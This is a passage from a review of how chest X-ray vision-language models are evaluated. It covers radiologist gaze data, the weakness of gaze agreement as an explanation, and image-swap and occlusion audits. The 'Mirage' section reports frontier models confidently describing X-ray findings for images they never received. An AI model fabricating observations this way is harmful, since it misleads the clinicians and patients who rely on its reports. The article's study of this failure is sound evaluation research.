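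CheXthought, released in April 2026, has far more readers, but none of them used an eye tracker. Its 501 readers came from 71 countries; 222 were attending radiologists, and the rest were residents and fellows. Between 2 and 36 of them read each X-ray, talking through their reasoning in a web browser while dragging the cursor over the areas they were considering. The cursor therefore records what readers chose to point at and misses quick glances they didn't follow up. CheXthought states that cursor tracking is not equivalent to gaze.

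The original radiology report became available to the reader after about two minutes, and the median reading took 5.3 minutes. Because the team defines "accuracy" as agreement with that same report, a reader who opened it could be counted as accurate for reasons unrelated to how they had searched the image.

### Models that learn from gaze

GazeX has 2 billion parameters and starts from a general model, Qwen2-VL. Its developers trained it on 2,442 REFLACX recordings to predict where radiologists' fixations clustered for a given finding, to follow short videos in which those clusters appear over the X-ray one after another, and to put shuffled videos back in order.

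Given the same findings, GazeX placed the centres of gaze clusters in positions that correlated more strongly with the radiologists' (0.63 both horizontally and vertically) than did a version of Qwen2-VL trained on boxes around the gaze (0.44 and 0.37). Its reports had a CheXbert F1 of 0.460 on MIMIC-CXR, and it scored 65% on a set of 780,014 questions generated from MIMIC-CXR, where an answer counted as correct if any of its phrases matched the reference. Removing any of the three training tasks lowered the report scores. The paper states that GazeX produces evidence that clinicians can verify, and lists the model's effects on missed findings and false alarms as future work.

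*Seeing Like Radiologists* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used gaze much more sparingly. Of the 240,422 images used to train its model, CoGaze, 1,711 (0.7%) had gaze data. For those images, the training rewarded the model when the patches it linked to a dictated sentence matched the patches the radiologist was looking at. CoGaze needs no gaze data after training. Adding the gaze reward to the basic version raised the CheXbert F1 of its reports from 0.507 to 0.522. Two other formulas for the reward gave 0.503 and 0.513 in the complete model, so the benefit depends on how the training uses gaze. Removing the patient's history and reason for examination lowered F1 from 0.525 to 0.499, a larger drop than leaving out gaze caused.

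*Look & Mark* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts radiologists' gaze into the prompt, with no additional training. It draws radiologists' boxes on the X-ray and adds a line of text for each box, naming the abnormality and giving the number of seconds a radiologist looked there. Three radiologists counted clinically significant errors in the resulting reports without knowing which method had produced them. CXR-LLaVA, a model that writes chest X-ray reports, averaged 2.18 errors without the boxes and text and 1.75 with them. MAIRA-2, without them, also averaged 1.75.

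The prompt in Look & Mark contains much of the answer. A model that receives the word "pneumothorax", a box and a viewing time can write a correct sentence about a pneumothorax without using the X-ray. The boxes also helped more than the gaze. Adding viewing times to the boxes made no difference for MAIRA-2 and worsened Qwen2.5-VL's average score by 10.8%.

None of these three papers tests, in its main experiments, whether an answer depends on a region of the image. Kim and colleagues draw marks on the X-ray, but none of the teams removes or alters a finding to see whether the output changes. *Gaze2Report*, which prompts a language model with gaze, likewise lists only scores for text and disease labels. Better scores after gaze training are evidence that gaze data helps, as more labelled images would, but they do not show whether the trained model uses the places where radiologists looked.

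### Treating a gaze match as an explanation

Some papers draw conclusions about a model's reasoning from gaze agreement. In *Eyes on the Image*, Riju, Joy and colleagues (2025) trained a disease classifier on MIMIC-Eye, and adding gaze supervision raised the correlation between its attention map and the radiologists' fixations to 0.306. They describe this as "confirming clinically relevant focus". But the training objective included that correlation, so the result mainly shows that the training worked. A correlation of 0.306 is also low.

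Ghelichkhan and Tasdizen (2025), in *A Comparison of Object Detection and Phrase Grounding Models*, use radiologists' gaze as a benchmark for explainability. For each sentence of a report, their software draws a box around the area where the radiologist looked while dictating it. They compute what share of a model's predicted box falls inside the gaze box, and call a prediction explainable if it falls inside. They conclude that a phrase-grounding model, which scored 48%, is more explainable than an object detector, which scored 26%.

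Gaze boxes are large, and on average they covered 75% of the area of the radiologists' own disease boxes. The score is a form of box precision, so a tiny predicted box inside a gaze box would get 100%. The detector had only the image, but the phrase-grounding model also received the radiologist's sentence, which often gives the location, such as "left lower lobe".

A match with radiologists' gaze would be evidence of sound reasoning only if radiologists recognised what they looked at, did not recognise things they had not looked at, and searched images in similar ways. The model's heat map would also have to play the same role for the model as gaze does for a radiologist. Research on how people read images, much of it older than these models, casts doubt on all of these assumptions.

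### Looking without recognising

Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine sorted missed lung nodules into three classes of error. In a search error, the radiologist's gaze never comes close to the nodule. In a recognition error, the gaze lands on the nodule but moves on too quickly for the radiologist to register it. In a decision error, the radiologist looks at the nodule long enough to register it but dismisses it as normal. In their 1978 study with Dennis Carmody, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. The radiologist had therefore looked at the nodule in about 70% of the misses. The study was small, so the exact shares are uncertain.

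In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of the lungs for nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty did not report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it, so judging by gaze records alone, they would seem to have examined it. The gorilla was probably easier to miss because it was dark and the radiologists were searching for small white spots.

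A radiologist may look at a real nodule for a second, mistake it for a blood vessel seen end-on, and report clear lungs. If a model outputs "No" to "Is there a nodule?" and its heat map is brightest on the same spot, the map agrees very well with the radiologist's gaze, even though the model and the radiologist are both wrong about the nodule.

MedGaze shows that a program can imitate gaze without making a diagnosis. It receives the radiologist's finished report and predicts where the radiologist looked. A radiologist who did not know the source judged 13 of 20 MedGaze scanpaths to be human, compared with 19 of 20 real ones.

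Gaze is also a loose guide to the location of findings that radiologists do report. Lee and colleagues compared the gaze heat map from each complete reading with the region that the same radiologist had marked for a finding. The hottest point was inside the region for 41% of the 987 findings, and the mean IoU was 0.20, partly because a reading may cover several findings while the map has only one hottest point. Still, a map of where each finding usually occurs, made from other patients' marked regions without any gaze data, did better, at 50% and 0.27. Limiting the gaze to the time of the dictated sentence and the 1.5 seconds before it raised the gaze figures to 62% and 0.28. A model that exactly reproduced a radiologist's gaze over a complete reading would therefore have its brightest point outside the marked region for most findings.

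### Recognising at a glance

Radiologists can also recognise an abnormality before they look directly at it. In 1975, Kundel and Nodine showed ten radiologists normal and abnormal chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too briefly for them to move their eyes around the image. The radiologists still detected 70% of the abnormalities, compared with 97% with unlimited viewing time. Kundel and Nodine concluded that reading begins with an impression of the whole image, which reveals large departures from normal and guides the eyes to the places that need checking.

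While looking at the heart on the invented patient's X-ray, a radiologist may already notice that the base of the left lung is white, and fixate on the fluid afterwards as a check. The heat map would be bright over the fluid whether those fixations led to the diagnosis or followed it, so it cannot show which happened.

In the data that Lee and colleagues used, 99.5% of findings had at least one fixation inside the marked region, so radiologists nearly always look at what they report. But a typical X-ray gets more than a hundred fixations, and one can easily fall inside a large region. The sample also includes only findings that the radiologist marked and mentioned, so we can learn little from it about those they missed.

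### Different searches, similar diagnoses

If good radiologists all searched X-rays the same way, a model could at least be compared with that. CheXthought has enough readers to examine whether they do. The team divided each X-ray into 16 zones and used a clustering program to sort the cursor paths into three groups by features such as length, coverage and backtracking. They labelled the groups broad, central and narrow.

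| Search style | Share of readings | Zones visited, of 16 | Agreement with the original report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 35.5% | 11.7 | 78.2% |
| Central | 32.3% | 10.0 | 73.6% |
| Narrow | 32.2% | 6.4 | 68.3% |

The readings divide almost evenly among the styles, so none is standard. Still, readers tended to begin beside the upper spine and to reach the edges of the lungs late. Readings in the broad style agreed with the report most often, but the differences are small by the team's own measure of effect size. The differences may also have causes other than the search. Readers who covered more of the image may have been more careful in general, or may have taken longer and had more chance to open the report.

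For seven findings, readers' accuracy had a statistically significant link to whether the cursor reached the finding within its first four recorded positions. For six of them, readers were more accurate when the cursor arrived later, which goes against the simple picture of skilled readers going straight to the disease. The difference for the seventh, pleural effusion, was negligible. The gap was largest for pneumothorax, where readers agreed with the report 39.7% of the time when they reached the finding early and 72.4% when they reached it later. For an enlarged heart, the figures were 23.0% and 42.0%.

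One explanation is that readers who survey the whole chest first make better judgements, which is the assumption behind the checklists used in radiology training. Another is that some of the later readers had already seen the report. *CheXthought* does not separate these explanations, so the result is weak evidence for any particular way of reading. It is still a reason to doubt scoring a model by how quickly its attention reaches the disease.

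More experienced radiologists agree more about the diagnosis but not about where to direct their attention. In CheXthought, agreement on findings, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.68 among second-year residents and 0.79 among attending radiologists. The median overlap between the areas they marked was slightly lower among attending radiologists, at 0.602 compared with 0.630 among the residents. The mean overlap of 0.60 across all readers depends little on where the disease is, so a model could match a typical reader's attention well after learning only the layout of the chest.

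Radiologists' gaze patterns differ most on normal X-rays. Awasthi and colleagues report that MedGaze did badly on some normal X-rays because radiologists scan them widely and with no consistent pattern. Comparing a model's map with one radiologist's gaze on a normal X-ray therefore mostly measures coincidental overlap.

### A heat map is not a gaze

Radiologists have to move their eyes because they see sharply in only one small area at a time. A vision-language model receives every patch of the X-ray at once and at the same resolution. Its attention weights and saliency maps summarize a calculation that had access to the whole image, which makes them hard to compare with gaze. Sadanandan and Behzadan also found that attention maps were almost useless as a guide to what MedGemma's answers depended on, which makes the comparison even harder to defend.

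The CheXthought team tested whether learning where experts direct their attention makes a model attend like an expert. They trained two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the same X-rays. One copy learned from the readers' written reasoning, and the other learned from that reasoning and the cursor coordinates that went with it. If it does, the second copy's heat maps should be closer to the readers' attention.

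The team made the heat maps with Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by how strongly the output responds to each. They compared the maps with the readers' attention on 300 new X-rays, using a residual form of correlation that presumably removes the pattern all chest X-rays share. That shared pattern inflated the scores in the invented example.

| | Trained on reasoning only | Trained on reasoning and attention |
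|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of heat maps with human attention | 0.083 | −0.004 |
| Accuracy on 600 X-rays from two other datasets | 52.3% | 62.7% |
| Accuracy on normal X-rays | 55.7% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy on abnormal X-rays | 49.0% | 54.3% |

The correlation was close to zero before attention training and zero after it. It rose for consolidation and atelectasis but fell for five other findings, including pneumothorax and an enlarged heart. Classification still improved, mostly because the model reported fewer false findings on normal X-rays.

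This result has two possible explanations. Grad-CAM may not show what the model uses, in which case its agreement with gaze was never informative. Or it may show this correctly, and the model became more accurate while using the image in a way that doesn't resemble human attention. Either way, anyone who chose between the two copies by gaze agreement would have picked the less accurate one. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of heat map, so other combinations could behave differently.

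### Search paths as hints

The best argument for attention data is that, if expert attention contains useful information, giving it to a model should improve the model's answers, whether or not its heat maps resemble a radiologist's gaze. CheXthought tested this on 150 normal and 150 abnormal X-rays, with two models not trained on its data. It added a text description of a search path, in one of the three styles, to the prompt. As a control, it used positions scattered at random over the image.

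Without hints, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking missed every correct finding in 124 of the 150 abnormal cases. The table gives the share of failed cases that each hint corrected.

| Hint | Qwen3-VL, missed findings | MedGemma 1.5, missed findings | Qwen3-VL, false findings on normal X-rays | MedGemma 1.5, false findings on normal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow path | 70% | 76% | 83% | 93% |
| Central path | 68% | 78% | 56% | 75% |
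| Broad path | 67% | 54% | 44% | 58% |
| Random points | 12% | 41% | 21% | 14% |

The improvement is large, and it cannot come merely from a push towards reporting more, since the same kind of hint also removed false findings from normal X-rays. The results with random points show that not just any list of coordinates would produce it. However, MedGemma recovered 41% of its missed cases even with random points, so some of its gain came from being prompted a second time or in a different form. But on normal X-rays that the models had already read correctly, every kind of hint added false findings, between 0.3 and 1.2 per image on average.

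The narrow path was the best hint overall, although readers who searched narrowly had agreed with the reports least often. The search patterns that work well for radiologists evidently differ from those that make useful prompts for a model. A short path that stays in one area may direct the model to that area, much as a bounding box does.

A pointer can also reveal the diagnosis. If the paths came from people who had read the same X-rays, a path that lingers at the base of the left lung would suggest an effusion even without the image, and a path that lingers nowhere would suggest a normal chest. The random points do not test for this, because they carry no information about the patient. Giving the models the expert paths without the X-rays would test for it, but the experiment did not include that condition.

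## Tests that change the image and keep the question

Overlap scores and gaze scores compare a model with a radiologist. In an intervention test, researchers instead ask the model a question about an X-ray, change the X-ray, ask the same question again, and compare the two answers. If the answers differ, the cause must be the change in the image, or chance if the model picks its words partly at random. Researchers usually remove chance by having the model always output its most probable word.

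### Four ways to change an X-ray

A radiologist drew a box around the invented patient's left effusion, from x 600 to 800 and y 600 to 900. Suppose a model correctly answers "Yes" to "Is there a pleural effusion?"

| Change | In the invented case | What the second answer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace the image | Send the question alone, or with a picture of random noise | What the model answers from the wording |
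| Swap in another patient's X-ray | Send an X-ray with an effusion, then one without | Whether the answer follows the finding from patient to patient |
| Black out the marked region | Cover x 600 to 800, y 600 to 900 | Whether the answer needs what is in the box |
| Black out an equal region elsewhere | Cover x 200 to 400, y 600 to 900 | How often a black rectangle alone changes the answer |

Swapping in another patient's X-ray is a fairer test than removal because the model still receives a real X-ray. The correct answer stays "Yes" after a same-label swap, where the new patient also has the finding, and becomes "No" after an opposite-label swap, where the new patient does not. But a swap also changes everything else about the patient. A model that detects pneumothorax from chest drains would usually pass, because patients without a pneumothorax seldom have a drain.

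Blacking out one region of an X-ray tests whether the model's answer depends on that region, while keeping the patient the same. But hospitals don't produce X-rays with black rectangles in them, and the answer may change only because the image looks unusual. The result means little without a comparison that blacks out a matching rectangle elsewhere in the image.

### Eight systems and 2,548 questions

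Lotfinia and colleagues made all four changes in one audit between May and September 2026. They tested eight systems with public parameters, but not CheXagent.

- Three general-purpose vision-language models: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B.
- Two medical vision-language models: MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B.
- Two text-only controls, which received the question and no X-ray: MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B.
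- One image-only classifier, which received the X-ray and no question. It combines an image encoder, RAD-DINO, with a small statistical model for each finding.

The 2,548 yes-or-no questions came from three sources. In the 452 from MS-CXR, the finding is always present and a radiologist has boxed it. The 1,400 from MIMIC-CXR are nearly balanced, with 50 patients who have the finding and 50 who do not for each of 13 findings, plus 100 normal X-rays. The remaining 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray, and 576 of those sentences contain a deliberately inserted error.

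The main rates start from the answers that were correct on the original X-ray:

- Kept after a same-label swap (the paper's "unrelated-image answer rate") = correct answers that stay the same ÷ all correct answers
- Changed after an opposite-label swap ("opposite-label flip rate") = correct answers that change ÷ all correct answers
- Swap premium = share changed after the opposite-label swap − share changed after the same-label swap
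- Changed after covering the box ("causal grounding rate") = correct answers that change ÷ all correct answers
- Occlusion premium = share changed after covering the box − share changed after covering an equal region elsewhere

Suppose a model correctly answers "Yes" for 100 patients with a finding. After a same-label swap, 22 answers become "No". After an opposite-label swap, 54 become "No", so the swap premium is 54 − 22, or 32 points. Covering the box changes 30 answers and covering a region of the same size elsewhere changes 10, so the occlusion premium is 20 points.

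The swap premium is also related to balanced accuracy on the new X-rays, which equals 50% plus half the premium. For each question, the model has now received one new X-ray with the finding and one without. It was right on 78% of those with the finding and 54% of those without, so its balanced accuracy is 66%. Any model that ignores the image has a premium of zero, whichever answer it gives more often.

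### What happened after the swaps

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Kept after same-label swap | Changed after opposite-label swap | Swap premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 72.2% (1,852 questions) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
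| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" to every question, even though it was given every X-ray. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about as many answers when the label stayed the same as when it reversed, so its answers depended on the image but did not follow the finding. Only the top four systems in the table gave answers that followed the finding.

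Even those four changed only about half of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap, whereas an ideal reader would have changed all of them. Their premiums convert to a balanced accuracy of 61% to 71% on the new X-rays. These figures don't show that the four ignored the X-ray half the time, because a system that used every X-ray but recognised findings poorly would produce the same figures as one that used the X-ray only some of the time.

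The results also varied by finding. The four systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation. For atelectasis, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%, which suggests that they gave nearly always the same answer to that question, regardless of the image.

Lotfinia and colleagues fixed their rule for sorting the systems before they ran the opposite-label swap. They applied it unchanged to 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a different hospital's data, and every system stayed in the same group as before. The text-only controls were certain to do so, because nothing in their input had changed. The groups also stayed the same when the researchers kept only the 680 MIMIC questions on which all three X-rays had the same view, AP or PA. The premiums of the four systems that used the image were somewhat lower on those questions, between 16.1 and 33.5 points, so differences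 between views may have contributed to the original figures.

### What a model can score without the X-ray

MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% on the MS-CXR questions without receiving any X-rays. It answers "Yes" to 93% of questions about whether a finding is present, and in MS-CXR the finding is always present. On the questions both models answered, it beat Gemma-4-26B by 4.5 points. On the nearly balanced MIMIC-CXR questions, it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering "No".

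Without the X-rays, the model scored 55.3% overall, higher than Mistral-Small-4-119B and LLaVA-Med-7B, which both had them. This excludes 251 sentence questions that it declined to answer, asking for the image instead. If those count as wrong, it scored 49.8%, still higher than both.

The image helps the models that use it. Lotfinia and colleagues compared the models' balanced accuracy with that of a text-only control on the 1,976 questions that need the X-ray. On the questions that both the model and the control answered, Gemma-4-26B scored 10.4 points higher than the control, Qwen3-VL-32B 7.7 points and MedGemma-1.5-4B 4.6 points. On the report sentences, however, the balanced accuracy of Gemma and Qwen was not significantly different from the control's.

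A common test is to remove the image and measure how far accuracy falls. The audit by Lotfinia and colleagues shows why the size of the fall is hard to interpret. The researchers replaced every X-ray with the same image of random noise, and then with the same photograph of a cat. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered "No" every time they answered a question about a finding. Gemma often declined to answer, and in 1,562 responses to the cat photograph it wrote that there was no chest. The classifier, which cannot decline, answered "Yes" 77% of the time for the noise image and 84% for the cat.

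Of the 1,852 questions about findings, 750 have "No" as the correct answer. Without an X-ray, a model that defaults to "No" would score 40%, and one that defaults to "Yes" would score 60%. The second model would seem to need the image less, but the difference in scores comes only from the default answers.

The phrasing of the request also matters. *CheXthought* describes a test in which four models received no image and were told to interpret "this CXR" with step-by-step reasoning. All four (MedGemma 1.5, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and two copies of that Qwen model trained by the team) reported findings every time. In the audit, by contrast, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding when there was no image. The audit's questions asked for a one-word answer, whereas an instruction to interpret an X-ray implies that one is attached.

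### Frontier models without the images

The largest commercial models also answer questions about images they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 questions about images, without the images, to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote Findings and Impression sections for a normal chest. Adding a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. The chat apps flagged the missing image more often than the APIs did, unless the message mentioned an attachment.

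The researchers also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. On average, a model's accuracy without images was 70% to 80% of its accuracy with them, and medical benchmarks were at the upper end. The next table gives this ratio, calculated from the researchers' counts, for MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 medical questions with five options each.

| Model | With images | Without images | Ratio |
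|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% |

Random guessing would score 20%, so chance accounts for part of each ratio. On yes-or-no questions, coin-toss guessing without the images would give a ratio of 71% for a model that scores 70% with them. Gemini-3-Pro's ratio is well below the reported average. Its accuracy was 37.9% without images and rose 39.9 points with them, which conflicts with the paper's statement that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them.

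Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how people or programs had written the questions and options. The frontier models had no such training, so this is not evidence that they use the same patterns. But the result shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray, and a medical model trained on the public part of that set could learn the same patterns.

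Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74% of the questions in MedXpertQA-MM. But if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, so the method also discards many sound questions. With the images, the three models still scored between 39% and 52% on the remaining questions, far above chance. The researchers write that they do not claim models never use images.

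Other 2026 results support that. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built from Chinese online consultations, patients' images raised the scores of frontier models by 14 to 20 points, from a text-only range of 23 to 35. Medical models that accept images gained less than 6 points. However, the options in a multiple-choice question can reveal the answer. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 42.9% of text-only exam questions when it received the five options without the question.

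*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions with and without the images. The strongest models of late 2026 were not included. At least one of the five was right without the image on 46% of the questions. This is weak evidence, because at least one model was right on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, while at least one of five random guessers would have been right on 70%. The gain from the image ranged from 1 to 77 points depending on the type of material. GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions without images, so its results rest on a small and unusual subset.

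Ahmed and colleagues show that a model can pass a blank-image test and still not use its images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general open model, on several mixtures of examples and counted how often it then answered as if an unsuitable image were the right one.

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image of the same kind | Refused a valid image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 2% |
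| Valid images | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Valid and blank images | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Valid, blank and wrong images | 0% | 17% | 22% |

Training on blank images taught the model to refuse only blank images. When given another image of the same kind, such as a different patient's X-ray, it still answered 92% of the time as if nothing were wrong. Adding wrong images to the training fixed most of these errors, but the model then refused more than a fifth of valid images. The remaining errors were most common for radiographs. Swapping images is also the more realistic test, because a hospital is more likely to attach the wrong patient's X-ray than a blank image.

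### Blacking out the marked region

Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the radiologist's box on each of the 452 MS-CXR X-rays. In separate tests, they covered a region of the same size in the far corner of the image and in a matched position, usually the box's mirror image on the other side of the chest.

| System | Box covered | Corner covered | Matched position covered | Occlusion premium (matched) |
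|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% | 4.0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.5 |

The first three columns of figures give the share of correct answers that changed. In all four systems, covering the box changed more answers than covering an equal region elsewhere, so the answers depended to some extent on the marked evidence. But at least two-thirds of the correct answers stayed the same with the box covered.

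The classifier was the most accurate of the four, with 430 of the 452 questions right, and it changed least. It cannot have ignored the X-ray, since it received nothing else, and it followed the label best after the swaps. Several explanations fit, and the audit does not separate them:

- The evidence may extend beyond the box. A black rectangle that exactly covers an enlarged heart still shows how wide the heart is, and the classifier changed only 1% of its answers about enlarged hearts.
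- The classifier may use other features that accompany the finding, such as tubes, a second disease, or the look of a bedside film.
- It tends to answer "Yes" to strange images, as it did to the cats. Every correct answer in this test is "Yes", so a push in that direction leaves the answer unchanged.
- Its training images included 252 of these 452 X-rays. Its accuracy was similar on the rest, 93.5% compared with 96.4%, so memory is probably a minor factor.

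If the first explanation is right, the classifier is sound and the box is a poor guide to what it requires. If the second is right, the classifier could fail on patients who have the disease without what usually accompanies it. A low rate of change is therefore a reason to investigate a system, but it is not a fault in itself.

A high rate of changed answers can also mislead. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 40% of its correct "Yes" answers when the researchers covered the box, more than any other system. But it had only 25 such answers, and it changed 44% of them when the researchers covered a corner instead and 48% when they covered the matched position. The 40% rate alone would have made the most erratic system in the audit look the best grounded.

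### Objections to black rectangles

A rectangle placed over an X-ray is unnatural input and can itself change a model's answer. Covering an equal region elsewhere measures how often this happens, but the result depends on the region chosen. A corner usually contains little of medical interest, so it is an easy control. A mirrored rectangle covers part of the opposite lung, which is a harder control, but it may hide real evidence when the disease affects both lungs. For the three vision-language models, mirrored rectangles changed 11% to 19% of correct answers, while rectangles that the researchers had to shift along the same side changed 3% to 6%. Subtracting the matched control's rate may therefore overcorrect for some findings. Editing the finding out of the X-ray, as RadEdit does, avoids the rectangle, but the edit may be imperfect.

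Every boxed finding in the test is present, so any drift towards a default answer of "No" looks like dependence on the box. This is a real concern, because the three vision-language models did answer "No" to noise and photographs. The control rectangles catch the part of the drift that any black area would cause. The swaps are a stronger safeguard because they include patients without the finding, for whom a correct "No" has to become "Yes".

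In 176 of the 452 cases, the finding had more than one box, and the researchers covered only one at a time, so the rest of the evidence stayed visible. Limiting the analysis to the 276 cases with a single box raised the rate from 29.8% to 37.6% for Gemma and from 6.3% to 7.4% for the classifier, but lowered it from 17.5% to 13.3% for Qwen. Multiple boxes therefore explain little of the classifier's low rate. Covering every box of a finding at once would test this directly.

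**Redundant evidence.** Suppose a model answers "Yes" if either the costophrenic angle is blunted or the heart has shifted away from the fluid. If both signs are present, covering the angle will not change the answer, although the model uses it. An answer also counts as unchanged if its probability falls from 99% to 51%. Measuring the shift in probability, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did for CheXagent, detects this partial dependence. MedGround-Bench adds the reverse test by editing everything outside the box. As a control, Lotfinia and colleagues instead asked radiologists to read the same blacked-out X-rays.

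Covering the box changed 72% of Gemma's correct answers on PA films and 21% on AP films, a difference that none of these controls explains. The two groups are not directly comparable, because enlarged hearts, on which Gemma often changed its answer, were more common among the PA films. Raising the image size from 224 by 224 to 512 by 512 pixels changed the rates on a sample of 100 cases by a few percentage points and did not change the order of the three vision-language models.

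### Radiologists on the same altered images

Two board-certified radiologists read 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, and answered the same question as the models. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the models scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The models that use the image had sensitivity similar to the radiologists', but they answered "Yes" for 40% to 49% of the patients without the finding. The radiologists had an advantage because they read 512-pixel images, while the models received 224-pixel ones.

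For the 100 patients with the finding, the radiologists also read versions of the images with either the marked box or a corner covered, in separate sessions. When the box was blacked out, one radiologist changed 38.4% of the correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three vision-language models that use the image changed between 20.5% and 27.7%, so by this measure they seem to depend on the marked region about as much as the radiologists do.

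The human figures are an uncertain basis for comparison, however. The researchers asked the radiologists to give their best judgement from whatever remained visible, and black rectangles appeared only on patients who had the finding, so a reader who noticed this could answer "Yes" because of the rectangle. The boxes were also less reliable than a reference standard should be. Of the 120 that two radiologists rated, one judged 58 accurate and the other 47. Even on the cases whose boxes one radiologist considered accurate, the two readers still differed widely, changing 62.2% and 24.4% of their correct answers.

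Results from a second set, reported alone, could have made it look as though a model had beaten three radiologists. All 80 cases in the set had the finding, and the researchers chose them partly because several models had failed on them. The radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. The text-only control scored 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answers "Yes", scored 100%.

### Occlusion, blur and reversed order in CheXthought

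*CheXthought* blacked out the region relevant to each labelled finding in 300 X-rays that its models had not trained on, then measured how often a model still reported the finding. This "persistence" was 4% for the copy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking trained on both reasoning and cursor positions, 6% for the copy trained on reasoning alone, 19.6% for the original Qwen model and 47.4% for MedGemma 1.5.

These figures seem to favour the trained copies, but the test did not black out an equal region elsewhere, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the rectangle itself. A model that seldom reports disease can also have low persistence. The original Qwen model was right on only 4% of abnormal images in other X-rays, and it had low persistence for most findings in the occlusion test. It still reported 75% of covered effusions, whereas MedGemma reported none. MedGemma's percentages for single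 findings are all multiples of a seventh or a quarter, so some may be based on as few as four to seven X-rays.

Two other tests changed the image without hiding a finding. In one, the team blurred the X-rays or lowered their resolution and checked whether the model mentioned the poor quality.

| Model | Mentioned blur | Mentioned low resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on reasoning and cursor positions | 100% | 90% |
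| Trained on reasoning alone | 100% | 30% |
| Original Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 100% | 62% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 20% | 12% |

A model that reports blur must be using some property of the image, unless it adds the same warning to every X-ray. The published comparison cannot rule this out because it does not include the warning rate for undamaged X-rays.

In the other test, each model received several X-rays of one patient in correct, reversed or shuffled order and described how the disease had changed. MedGemma 1.5 was right for 59% of patients with the correct order, 43% with a shuffled one and 24% with a reversed one. Its answers appear to have relied on an expected course of the disease. The copy trained on reasoning and cursor positions was right for 95%, 80% and 87% of patients, respectively.

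### Whether a model's confidence helps

A radiologist who uses a model in daily work is unlikely to repeat each case with a blacked-out image, so it would help if the model's confidence gave the same information. Lotfinia and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the model gave to "Yes" or "No". Among correct MS-CXR answers, they compared the average confidence of those that changed when the box was blacked out with the average for those that did not.

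| System | Confidence, answer changed | Confidence, answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 68.7% | 91.2% |

On average, all four systems were less confident in the answers that depended on the marked region. Some of this gap is arithmetic, since a "Yes" at 55% needs a much smaller change to become a "No" than one at 99.9%. Lotfinia and colleagues ran no significance test on these averages. Still, trusting only the most confident answers would tend to select those that do not depend on the marked region. It also would not reliably screen out errors, because the systems' average confidence in their wrong answers was between 81% and 98%.

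## Whether the written reasoning is correct and is what produced the answer

A model's confidence is a poor guide to what its answer depended on. Its written reasoning might be a better guide, because a radiologist can compare each sentence with the film. For the invented patient with the left effusion, a model might write, "The base of the left lung is white. The left costophrenic angle is blunted. Fluid causes both, so there is an effusion," and then answer "Yes".

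Three properties of such a trace matter:

- Its statements about the image are true.
- Its steps support the conclusion, so a radiologist who accepted them would have good reason to answer "Yes".
- The answer depended on those steps, and would have been different if they had been different.

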